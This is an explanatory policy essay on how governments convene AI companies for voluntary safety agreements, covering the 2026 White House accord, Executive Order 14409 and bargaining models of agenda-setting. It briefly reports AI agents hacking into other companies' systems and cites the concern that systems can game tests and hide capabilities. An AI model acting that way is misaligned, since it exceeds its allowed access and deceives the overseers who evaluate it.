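# How governments convene AI companies when officials lack technical expertise

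## What a government convenor does and what expertise it may lack

A government convenor is a public body that brings AI companies together to agree on something, usually safety measures and usually before any law requires them. Its officials tend to be lawyers, financiers or administrators, who know far less about AI systems than the companies they invite. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump held such a meeting at the White House, where executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord promising internal safety controls, outside audits and board oversight.

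The meeting began as a closed-door lunch. Afterwards, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), Trump joined the executives on the White House driveway and took reporters' questions for about 30 minutes while they stood behind him. He likened the pact to a constitution. He also pulled forward Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who said the companies would develop "robust internal controls". The companies promised, among other things, to work to ensure that their AI tools do not hack into technical systems in unintended ways. OpenAI and Anthropic had already reported that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems.

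Testing that promise takes a specialist, who has to run the model on a practice network with the tools and time it would have in real use, then work out from the logs whether it strayed. *Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) lists the officials who had accepted the invitation: the vice president, the secretaries of the Treasury and Commerce, the White House chief of staff, her deputy, the White House counsel, the head of NASA, the president's science adviser, the national cyber director and the director of national intelligence. A few of these jobs involve technology, but none consists of testing AI models, and the list includes nobody from the government's own AI testing centre. Five days later, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new task force on AI. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission,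 the US financial markets regulator (Combs, *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force*, 2026).

### Convening, regulating, buying and setting standards

The outcome of a convening depends on consent. The convenor picks a subject, invites people, offers or accepts a text and asks for signatures, and a company that dislikes the result can leave without signing. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended on 29 September but did not sign. A convenor may have legal power to impose a rule if the talks fail, but it needs no legal power to convene. The task force that Clayton leads has no statutory authority or budget (Stan, 2026), but it can still invite companies to a meeting.

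The practice predates the present administration. In May 2023, President Joe Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris "convened the CEOs" of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the White House announcement of the promises that followed. The White House then hosted a second meeting, on cybersecurity, at the companies' request.

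A government can regulate a company without its agreement. In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the controls effectively took the models off the market, and that the government then worked with Anthropic on the models' security before making them available again. Anthropic's agreement may have made the process smoother, but the controls did not depend on it.

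When a government buys AI, its influence comes from the contract. A foreign ministry that pays for a model to help with geopolitical analysis can write conditions into the purchase. But there may also be less public information about how the model performs. According to *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026), states don't like to reveal where they use AI, and developers face commercial and contractual pressure to keep quiet about failures in classified work.

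Standard-setting produces a written specification of what a system or process must do and how to test it. In November 2026 the US government's testing centre published a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra help an AI model gives a person attempting a task. NIST announced the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) and invited public comment until 22 February 2027. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term federal agencies have had to use for AI since an executive order of September 2026.) Commenting on a draft commits nobody to anything, and a company can ignore the finished guide unless a law, contract or agreement refers to it.

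These activities overlap in practice. In August 2026 the White House discussed a framework for evaluating AI models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, and did not publish it. Formally this was a convening, but two months earlier the same government had pulled one participant's models from sale, so the companies can hardly have taken its requests as mere suggestions. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Fortune, objected to rules for such an important technology being both secret and voluntary. Officials can also confuse these activities, and one who treats a signed promise as a regulation will eventually try to use an enforcement power that doesn't exist.

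Four public bodies do much of the technical and supervisory work around such meetings:

- NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the US standards agency, and its AI work covers research, testing, guidelines and standards.
- CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is the testing centre inside NIST and industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing and joint research on commercial AI.
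- UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, is the British government's testing body, which examines leading models, in some cases before their release.
- The EU AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act.

### Three kinds of knowledge

The phrase "technical expertise" is too imprecise to describe what the officials at the lunch lacked. The sociologists of science Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk with the people who do it. Someone with interactional expertise can follow specialists' disputes and notice a weak answer without being able to run the experiments. Collins acquired it by spending years among gravitational-wave physicists. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on the limits of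 AI oversight, uses this distinction to describe how far the public can judge a technology.

In AI, a person with contributory expertise can train a model, or write an evaluation, run it and explain an odd result. Interactional expertise allows an official to ask a company how many attempts its testers gave the model at each task, and to tell when the reply doesn't answer the question.

A convenor also needs non-technical knowledge of how to run the process: identifying whom an agreement will affect, sending everyone the draft at the same time, recording who asked for which change, getting participants to declare conflicts of interest, and attaching a name and a date to each promise. Lawyers and administrators often know this work well. Clayton's years at a financial regulator are probably more useful for it than a computer science degree.

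The tasks of a convenor draw on these in different proportions.

| Task | Knowledge it needs most | Where that knowledge comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to convene | Process | Knowing the government's legal powers and what happens if talks fail |
| Setting the agenda, guest list and draft | Process, some questioning | Seeing which risks a company's draft leaves out |
| Testing technical claims | Questioning, with building on call | Asking for the method behind a result, then having someone repeat the test |
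| Choosing who writes standards | Process, some questioning | Balancing the committee, and grasping what a clause would demand of a company |
| Spotting undue industry influence | Process and questioning | Tracing a change to its proposer, and judging the technical reason for it |
| Checking that companies keep promises | Process for deadlines, building for results | Confirming that a company hired an auditor is easy; confirming that a safety control works is hard |
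| Running an evaluation | Building | Designing the test and getting the model's full ability to show |
| Staffing a testing unit | Process, some building | Securing money and posts, and telling a strong candidate from a fluent one |

Running an evaluation is the only task in the table that an official cannot do without technical help. Officials are likely to do several of the others badly if they lack the knowledge to question experts. This is the kind of knowledge a lawyer can most plausibly acquire in office, because it comes from long conversations with practitioners rather than laboratory work. Officials who change jobs every two years may not have time to acquire it.

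### What the company knows and the official does not

Economists use the term information asymmetry for dealings in which one side knows much more than the other. For example, a company might tell a ministry that its new model is safe to release because, in testing, it gave novices no real help in planning a chemical attack. The statement may be true, but the official who receives it still doesn't know what it means.

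The company might have tested the model with a written chemistry exam, or it might have compared two groups of volunteers planning the same harmless stand-in task, one with the model and one without. The exam measures what the model knows, while the comparison comes closer to measuring uplift, or how much the model helps people do the task. The two tests can lead to different conclusions.

Test results also depend on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability through better prompts, extra tools and repeated attempts. The number of attempts alone can change the conclusion. If a model completes a dangerous task on 5% of tries, a tester who tries once will most likely see it fail, while a tester who makes 50 independent tries has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of seeing at least one success. Both can report their results honestly, but an official who reads only the conclusions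 will think they tested different models.

Omissions are even harder to spot, because the documents a company provides don't show what it left out. The company may have tested the model only with its safety filters on, or only in English. It may have run a test with alarming results, decided that the design was flawed and left it out, perhaps for good reasons. An official can ask about each of these possibilities, but only if they think of it.

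The gap is wider for systems that a company uses only in-house. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that regulators cannot find out independently which internal systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them, so they depend on what the company chooses to disclose. The paper also identifies a circular problem in the law, because a regulator must know a system's computing power, abilities and uses to establish jurisdiction, but cannot compel the company to reveal those facts until it has jurisdiction. New York's frontier AI legislation partly addresses this problem. According to the paper, it requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with a state office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and to renew it every two years.

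Besides the model itself, officials can't see a company's internal safety warnings. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a New York Times report, published on the day of the White House lunch, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside such warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Even a skilled evaluation of the models would not have revealed those warnings, which were in the company's records and its employees' memories.

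*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that full disclosure would solve only part of the problem. Disclosure ends secrecy, but it doesn't help an overseer who has every document and still cannot judge the system, and it helps even less once a system can game its tests and hide what it can do. The paper contrasts this with nuclear inspection, where inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotope ratios. Nobody has an equivalent measure of what a model can reason through. The argument seems right about the most capable systems. It matters less for a ministry deciding what to ask for next week, because much of what officials don't know today consists of ordinary facts that companies haven't disclosed, such as the number of attempts in a test.

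### Whether good process is enough

One view holds that officials can manage all this with a sound process and good advisers. Officials routinely decide questions they do not personally understand. Judges hear patent cases, for example, and health ministers approve vaccines. The Trump administration's version, as Isenstadt and Curi describe it, is to rely on the industry's own expertise to set guardrails. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes a more careful case for keeping most of the expertise outside government. Auditing a frontier model takes deep specialisation and long access to confidential material, the models change quickly, and most governments struggle to hire and keep people who can do the work. The paper therefore proposes leaving most audits to private firms under public oversight, which it argues would also prevent any single institution from controlling how AI is checked.

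The opposing view is that a government unable to test claims will approve whatever the industry offers. Zuckerberg told reporters on 29 September that the company leaders had drafted the list of principles, and Trump said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). If no official can tell a demanding control from one that is only for show, the companies' draft is the only informed one. People who hold this view point to industries where the state does its own testing. The US road safety agency, for example, crashes cars into walls with dummies inside and publishes the data (ABC News, 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*), so it does not have to rely on carmakers' claims about how their cars behave in a crash.

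Some people also doubt that either approach will work. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that no agency can gather the scattered, fast-changing knowledge that good technology rules require, and that agencies that rely on industry for it invite regulatory capture, in which policy comes to serve the industry's interest. Dickinson would mostly leave AI to the general law of fraud, contract and injury. The argument is strong against officials who try to predict where AI is going and write detailed rules for it. It seems much weaker against testing, because measuring what a finished model can do now requires no forecast.

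An official who cannot test a model may still be able to choose and supervise people who can, and the case for good process depends on this. But most people with current knowledge of frontier models work for the companies, used to work for them, or hope to sell them something. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that private audits without public oversight could turn into "compliance theater". To prevent that, someone in government has to be able to tell a real audit from a staged one. That requires at least enough knowledge to question the auditors, and probably a few government employees who have tested models themselves.

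## Deciding whether to convene, who leads and what leverage the government has

Deciding whether to hold talks with AI companies is mostly about bargaining. An official has to work out why a company would agree to do something expensive that no law requires, and the reason is usually a government power that a lawyer or financier already understands. This also affects which agency should lead, because some agencies hold more of these powers than others, and those agencies are often not the ones that know most about AI.

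### What a government can offer or threaten

The government's most obvious power is the threat of law. According to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026), a bill from Senator Josh Hawley would require the Energy Department to review advanced AI systems, and developers could not opt out. An official can raise such a bill in a meeting without knowing how the reviews would work. Governments can also use powers they already have. The export controls that took two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026 presumably reminded other developers of this.

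Governments are also large customers, so a company that wants their contracts has a reason to attend when officials call a meeting. Trump signed a memorandum that month telling national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Purchasing rules can affect the wider market too. California's certification scheme for AI vendors covers only suppliers to the state but may shape what other buyers expect, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026).

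Intelligence agencies can offer classified information, for example about foreign hackers trying to break into a company's data centres. Publicity is even easier to provide, since companies that sign an agreement get a photograph with the president and journalists will ask the others why they stayed away.

The government can also make it safer for rivals to talk to each other. Companies that agree on when or how to release their products risk breaking competition law, even if their purpose is safety, and an official's presence doesn't make the agreement lawful. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 may protect companies from antitrust and other claims when they exchange certain information about cyber threats, but Ropes & Gray advise companies to confirm that the act covers what they share. It probably wouldn't cover a joint promise to delay a dangerous model. The act also expires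 unless Congress keeps extending it, so a convenor should check that it is still in force. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, now helps to lead the president's AI task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Companies can therefore at least ask one of the enforcers before they agree to something.

### The shadow of hierarchy

Political scientists use the phrase "shadow of hierarchy" for the possibility that a government will impose rules if an industry doesn't regulate itself. Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, studied environmental self-regulation in two European industrial sectors and found that the threat of legislation made companies willing to regulate themselves. Once the voluntary agreements had prevented a law, however, the government had weak control over how companies carried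 them out, and the two sectors performed differently because their market incentives differed.

The threat of legislation influences companies mostly before they sign an agreement. An official who announces that the agreement has made legislation unnecessary removes the companies' main reason to comply. It seems better to give the agreement an end date or to keep a draft bill ready.

A credible threat of legislation can still fail. Niclas Meyer examined self-regulation in European intermodal transport, where freight moves between ships, trains and lorries. Companies found the European Commission's threat to legislate very credible, and public authorities had a fairly high degree of control over the private process. In theory, self-regulation should have succeeded under these conditions, but the threat did not have the effect the Commission wanted. This single case doesn't overturn the general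 argument, but it suggests that a convenor should check whether companies can deliver what they are being pushed towards.

### How much a threat is worth

The economists Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled a regulator bargaining with polluters under the threat of legislation. They concluded that companies generally agree to cut more pollution when legislation is more likely.

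Simple arithmetic captures the main idea. Suppose that a law would cost a company L dollars, and that the law has a probability p of passing if the talks fail. Refusing to sign then has an expected cost of p × L. A company that cares only about expected cost will accept a commitment that costs C dollars as long as:

C ≤ p × L

If a law would cost a company $500 million and has a 20% chance of passing, the company will accept commitments costing up to $100 million. At a 2% chance, it will accept only up to $10 million, and skillful chairing of the meeting cannot make up for the difference.

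The government also has to compare the deal with what it would get otherwise. In Segerson and Miceli's model, when there is only one company, an agreement that benefits both sides always exists. One reason is that a company may be able to do the same work for less money if it chooses its own methods. Suppose complying with the law would cost the company $500 million, it could provide the same protection its own way for $400 million, and protection rises in proportion to spending. If the law has a 20% chance of passing, the public can expect 20% of its protection on average. The company could provide that much for $80 million, and it would be willing to spend up to $100 million, its expected cost from the law, which would buy 25%. Any deal between those amounts is better for both sides than no deal, but even the best one provides only a quarter of the protection the law would.

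The calculation so far assumes that signing makes the threat disappear. In reality a legislature might pass the law anyway. If p₀ is the probability of a law without a deal and p₁ is the probability with one, the most the company would spend is (p₀ − p₁) × L. These are invented figures for the $500 million law:

| Chance of the law without a deal | Chance of the law with a deal | Most the company would spend |
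|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | $100 million |
| 2% | 0% | $10 million |
| 20% | 15% | $25 million |
| 90% | 90% | Nothing |

In the bottom row of the table, the company gains nothing by signing, even though a law is almost certain, because signing doesn't change what happens. A threat works only if the company believes that an agreement will remove it.

This calculation leaves out reputation. A company might accept a commitment that costs more than the threat is worth because making the commitment reassures customers, helps with recruitment or wins a government contract. After a series of embarrassing hacking incidents, these benefits could easily matter more to an AI company than any bill in Congress. A company may also sign a $100 million promise for the publicity and spend much less, if it expects that nobody will notice.

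Free riding works against the convenor. Suppose six companies each face the 20% chance of a law that would cost them $500 million apiece, and five signatures would persuade the legislature to drop the bill. A company that lets the other five sign avoids an expected cost of $100 million and spends nothing. If every company reasons this way, the talks collapse. Segerson and Miceli find that free riding can make an agreement less likely. However, *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000) shows that a subgroup of companies can still have an incentive to take part when the alternative is a tax on the whole industry.

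That result is less reassuring for AI than for pollution. Factories can compensate for another factory's emissions by cutting more of their own, but if one AI developer releases a model able to attack hospitals, the others can't make up for it by being more careful. A convenor dealing with this kind of risk needs to know which companies' absence would make the agreement pointless, and could write it to take effect only once those companies have signed.

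Companies can also change p, the probability of a law, by lobbying against the bill or by adopting modest safety measures early so that legislators feel less need to act. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* treats this probability as the outcome of a lobbying contest between a green group and a polluter group. In that model, agreements that leave society better off still emerge, and they are more efficient than the pollution quota the legislature would have imposed. By contrast, Hansen (1997), in *Environmental Regulation through Voluntary Agreements*, finds that agreements can raise companies' costs and make society worse off. The models reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions about how politics works, so an official can't use them to judge whether a particular AI agreement is worth having.

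Little of what the official needs to find out is technical. To estimate p, the official can count votes, read committee schedules and ask whether the president would sign. To estimate L, the official can ask each company separately what the bill would cost it and compare the answers. Companies have an incentive to exaggerate this figure in public. That slightly helps the convenor, because a company that has told Congress a bill would be ruinous can't easily say it has no reason to avoid the bill.

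### The fallback in late 2026

If federal talks had produced nothing by the end of 2026, large AI developers in the United States would still have duties under state law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the act requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

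Such a fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company above the threshold, so the fines alone give companies little reason to bargain. The work of complying and the publicity around an incident report probably matter more to them. A federal convenor gains little from a company's promise to publish a safety framework, because California already requires one. It is more useful to ask for things that these two state laws don't require, such as early government access to models, or the outside audits that Illinois will require from 2028.

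The federal government has meanwhile tried to weaken this fallback. A proposed moratorium on state AI laws failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip it from a budget bill. Trump then signed an order in December 2025 telling federal agencies to challenge state AI regulation, and in March 2026 the White House proposed a single national standard, according to Ropes & Gray. An executive order can't repeal a state law, which would take a court ruling or preemption, where a federal law overrides state ones. But every step towards preemption without strong federal rules gives companies less to lose by walking out of federal talks, so the administration has been weakening its own bargaining position.

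Preemption can also turn the threat of federal legislation into a reward. Suppose a company would spend $300 million complying with many state laws, and one federal law would replace them all at a cost of $200 million. The company would save $100 million if Congress acted, so threatening it with that law would achieve nothing. Congress could get more by offering to override the state laws in return for something companies would otherwise resist, such as mandatory testing.

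A federal law is more likely under the Congress that takes office in January 2027. Democrats won both houses in November 2026. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the agenda, with hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). Some Republicans, including Hawley, already support mandatory reviews. Representative Lori Trahan co-sponsors the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would place oversight of frontier AI in a civilian-led federal framework (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, 2026).

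Trump would still have to sign such a law, unless two thirds of both houses overrode his veto. If Congress had a 50% chance of passing a $500 million law and he had a 20% chance of signing it, the overall probability would be 10%, which supports $50 million of commitments. These figures are made up, but splitting the probability this way shows an official where the threat is weakest, which in this case is the president, whose own administration is doing the convening. In *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026), Scott Kupor, a co-chair of the AI task force, says that acting on "a static set of knowledge" could lead to rules with unintended consequences. He may be right, but companies that hear this from a convenor will lower their estimate of the probability of a law.

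The AI labs that signed the September accord have still agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The new Congress, the hacking incidents or both may have encouraged this, but it is hard for outsiders to tell.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It followed Anthropic's April announcement of Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. The order set up two projects with different leaders, though commentators often treat them as one project.

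The Treasury leads one of them, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Its job is to coordinate scanning for flaws, confirm that reported flaws are real, and decide which to patch first. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can choose whether to take part.

The other project is a way for the government to examine powerful models early. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the US signals intelligence agency) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, which helps to protect civilian networks) 60 days to design it with other departments. Under the order, the process works as follows:

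1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The government assesses the model's hacking ability with a classified set of tests. The director of the NSA decides whether it is over the threshold, after consulting officials including the national cyber director and the head of CISA.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
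4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days end when the model is released to trusted partners, which may be well before a public launch. The order also states that none of this authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. A company's reason to expect the process to become compulsory would have to come from outside the order, for example from Congress or the government's treatment of Anthropic.

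An earlier draft of the order went further. Trump had planned to sign it on 21 May but pulled out that day, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. CIO Dive reported that the draft had allowed a review of up to 90 days, which technology executives and some of Trump's advisers considered too long. At a hearing, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, instead told senators that the only change was a shorter deadline for setting up the clearinghouse (FedScoop, *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout*, 2026). CIO Dive's version seems more reliable, because analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared the order with a leaked draft and found the same cut. If so, the industry helped to cut an optional review by two thirds before anyone had agreed to it, as the arithmetic would predict when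 the threat of a law is small.

CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* also doubted that the order would change much. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let the Commerce Department's testing centre examine their models before release.

Officials took the finished framework to a group of companies at the White House on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers only closed models, whose developers do not release the underlying files, that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define which capabilities or risks qualify. During the review, companies would keep the model in a high-security environment, log who used it and limit their own employees' access. Limiting employees' access could be the most burdensome part of the deal for a company that does much of its research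 with its newest model.

CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, although the order required only the tests to be secret. Keeping the rest secret seems self-defeating in a voluntary scheme, because companies that officials didn't brief may not join without knowing what it involves. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported this concern in the industry. Smaller developers also told Nolan that they feared customers would come to prefer models with the government's approval.

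### Whether the Treasury and the NSA should lead

Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, called the Treasury's leadership of the clearinghouse "deeply concerning". "Neither AI nor cybersecurity are core competencies of the Treasury Department," he told CIO Dive, blaming the choice on earlier cuts to the government's cybersecurity agencies. Funding may also be a problem. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

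The case for having the Treasury lead is that it can bring the relevant people together. In April, Bessent and Jerome Powell, who then chaired the Federal Reserve, had gathered the heads of the largest US banks to discuss Mythos. Bessent was also in touch with the main AI developers. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, defended the choice by saying that the biggest threats from AI-assisted hacking involve financial gain and that CISA would work alongside the Treasury (FedScoop). Speed probably mattered too. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute in which Bessent thought the national cyber director was responding too slowly to the new model.

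Both sides have a point, because they are talking about different jobs. A finance ministry is good at bringing bank executives and AI developers together, but checking whether a reported software flaw is real takes engineers. The Treasury could reasonably have convened the talks and then handed the clearinghouse to CISA, and Leiserson's criticism is strongest if the Treasury never makes that handover.

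The NSA has plenty of technical skill, but the objection to its role is that it both sets the threshold and decides which models exceed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves nobody outside the agency to catch mistakes, and proposes independent assessors. Someone interviewed by Fortune (2026) welcomed the voluntary approach but called the director's discretion a "dangerous precedent", because the government could use it against a company it was fighting with. This worry is plausible, since Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the administration over a Pentagon contract at the time. Ropes & Gray adds that foreign developers may hesitate to hand a model to an American intelligence agency.

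There are still good reasons to give the NSA the job. It knows how skilled attackers work, and it can handle test results that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Publishing the tests would also let developers train their models to do well or badly on them. But this is a reason to keep the tests secret, not the rules around them. An exam board can publish its syllabus and appeals procedure without publishing next year's questions. The government could similarly say in general terms what makes a model "covered" and let a different body review disputed decisions.

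By October the reviews had moved to Commerce, and sources told Curi that the department had already reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Clayton's task force had taken over AI policy more widely, though its members disagreed about how much oversight they wanted. Moving the reviews to Commerce probably put them nearer to the government's AI testers, but companies had now dealt with several sets of officials in about four months. A company that doesn't know who speaks for the government can wait for a more sympathetic official, or ask one department for what another has refused. Officials don't need technical knowledge to decide who leads, and they should decide before sending the first invitation.

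### When to legislate or wait instead

Some goals would cost companies too much to achieve through voluntary talks. If officials want companies to delay profitable models for months, but avoiding a possible law is worth only a few million dollars to them, the companies will either refuse or sign something vague. Voluntary talks also fail when safety depends on every developer taking part and one of them stays away. The Congressional Research Service warns that the June order could leave gaps if major developers decline to join. An official who expects either problem should take it to the legislature, because another meeting won't change the companies' incentives.

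Officials can also learn from how companies behave during the talks. If companies offer only what they already do, or what a state law already requires, the agreement will add little. If they break an earlier promise and nothing happens to them, they have less reason to take the next one seriously. If they all say privately that they would accept a rule as long as it bound their competitors, the main obstacle is free riding, which a law solves directly.

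Kupor's worry about rigid rules is a stronger reason to draft a law carefully than to have no law. A statute can require companies to give the government access and report incidents, since those duties should rarely need to change. It can leave the tests to an agency that can revise them every few months.

Waiting makes sense when the government isn't ready to bargain. If departments are still fighting over who leads, or nobody can say what the companies should do differently after the meeting, the companies will supply their own draft. Waiting can also make sense when the government's position is about to improve. An official bargaining in December 2026 knows that a Congress more interested in AI laws arrives in January, and might get stronger commitments by waiting a few weeks. If a company plans to release a dangerous model before then, waiting is risky, but the official could ask for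 a short, specific promise about that release, with an expiry date, and leave the larger agreement until the new committees have started work.

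## Setting the agenda, the guest list and the draft text

Once an official decides to hold talks with AI companies, somebody has to choose the question, invite the participants, write a first draft and set a deadline. These tasks take little technical knowledge, but they determine much of the outcome. Participants spend most of the talks arguing over the draft's wording, and may never discuss a subject it leaves out. If the government doesn't do these tasks, a company probably will.

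### What the first draft is worth

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal, 1978) models votes on public spending in which an official proposes a budget and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a level fixed in advance. Voters who dislike that level will accept a budget quite far from the one they want, and the official can take advantage of this.

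The same reasoning applies to an AI agreement. In a hypothetical example, strictness runs from 0 to 100, with the present rule at 10, the companies' ideal at 20 and the government's ideal at 50. Each side prefers whichever option is closer to its ideal.

Suppose first that the companies write the draft and the government can only accept or refuse it. Refusing leaves the rule at 10, which is 40 points from the government's ideal of 50, so the government will accept anything between 10 and 90. The companies propose their own ideal, 20, and the government accepts.

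If the government writes the draft, the companies are the ones who must accept or refuse. The present rule is only 10 points from their ideal, so they will accept nothing above 30. The government proposes 30. (The companies are indifferent at exactly 30, and the model assumes that they then agree.)

If failed talks would instead lead to a law at 60, the government will accept anything from 40 to 60, so the companies propose 40 when they write the draft. The companies would accept anything up to 60, so the government proposes its own ideal of 50 when it writes the draft.

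In this example, the government gains 10 points from writing the draft, whichever fallback applies, and 20 points from having the law as the fallback, whoever drafts. The fallback therefore matters more than who writes the text. A government that let companies write it, with a law certain to follow if they failed, would get 40 points, while one that wrote it itself with no law behind it would get 30.

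But officials can rarely promise that a law will pass. Suppose that it passes with probability p if the talks fail, that an agreement removes the threat, and that each side wants to minimise its average distance from its ideal. If the companies refuse a deal, they will end up an average of 10 + 30p points from their ideal. They will therefore accept a government draft as strict as 30 + 30p, although the government has no reason to go beyond 50. If the companies draft, the government will accept anything from 10 + 30p up to a limit far stricter than either side wants.

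| Chance that a law at 60 follows failed talks | Result if companies draft | Result if the government drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 30 |
| 20% | 20 | 36 |
| 50% | 25 | 45 |
| 100% | 40 | 50 |

If the companies write the draft, a 20% chance of a law gains the government nothing, because the companies can still propose their ideal terms and have them accepted. The threat of a law affects their draft only when the chance of one passes one in three. Writing the draft makes the most difference, 20 points, when that chance is between one third and two thirds. So an official with a moderate threat, which is probably a common position, has a strong reason to write the first draft.

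The same analysis applies to the guest list. Suppose three companies have ideal rules of 15, 20 and 45, and the present rule of 10 stays in place if they reach no agreement. They would accept rules up to 20, 30 and 80 respectively. A government that insists on all three signatures can get no more than 20, but if it lets the most reluctant company leave, it can get 30 from the other two. Whether that is better depends on how much damage the absent company could do on its own.

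The model leaves out two things that matter in practice. First, a government can usually send a draft back with changes, which makes writing the first version less valuable. But revising takes time, and a draft that arrives a day or two before a public signing is close to take-it-or-leave-it. Second, real agreements cover many subjects, while the model has a single scale. A company can accept strict wording on audits and still do well if the draft never mentions government access to its AI systems.

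### How Zuckerberg came to draft the White House Accord

In May 2026 the Trump administration had its own draft, an earlier and stricter version of Executive Order 14409. People who spoke to Semafor said that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, were among those who persuaded the White House to call off the signing. OpenAI supported the order. Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reported that Sacks feared voluntary vetting would work like a licensing system and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory.

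In September the first draft came from the industry. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to a conversation at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the week before the White House lunch, where Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives. According to reports summarised by Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Zuckerberg then discussed some principles with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and sent a draft round before the lunch, while Huang gathered support among the guests.

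The account rests on several anonymous sources. Gold had one, and two others confirmed the story. Politico then cited five people familiar with the meeting, who described Zuckerberg as the accord's chief architect. Two of them said that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text before the lunch. Meta declined to comment to Politico, but Zuckerberg had already told reporters that company leaders drafted the principles. The outline of the story is therefore probably right. It is much less clear how much the officials changed the draft, and so whether the government bargained or simply approved what it received.

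The result was a single page, with a second page for signatures. It is called both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
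2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An external auditor or evaluator independently assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

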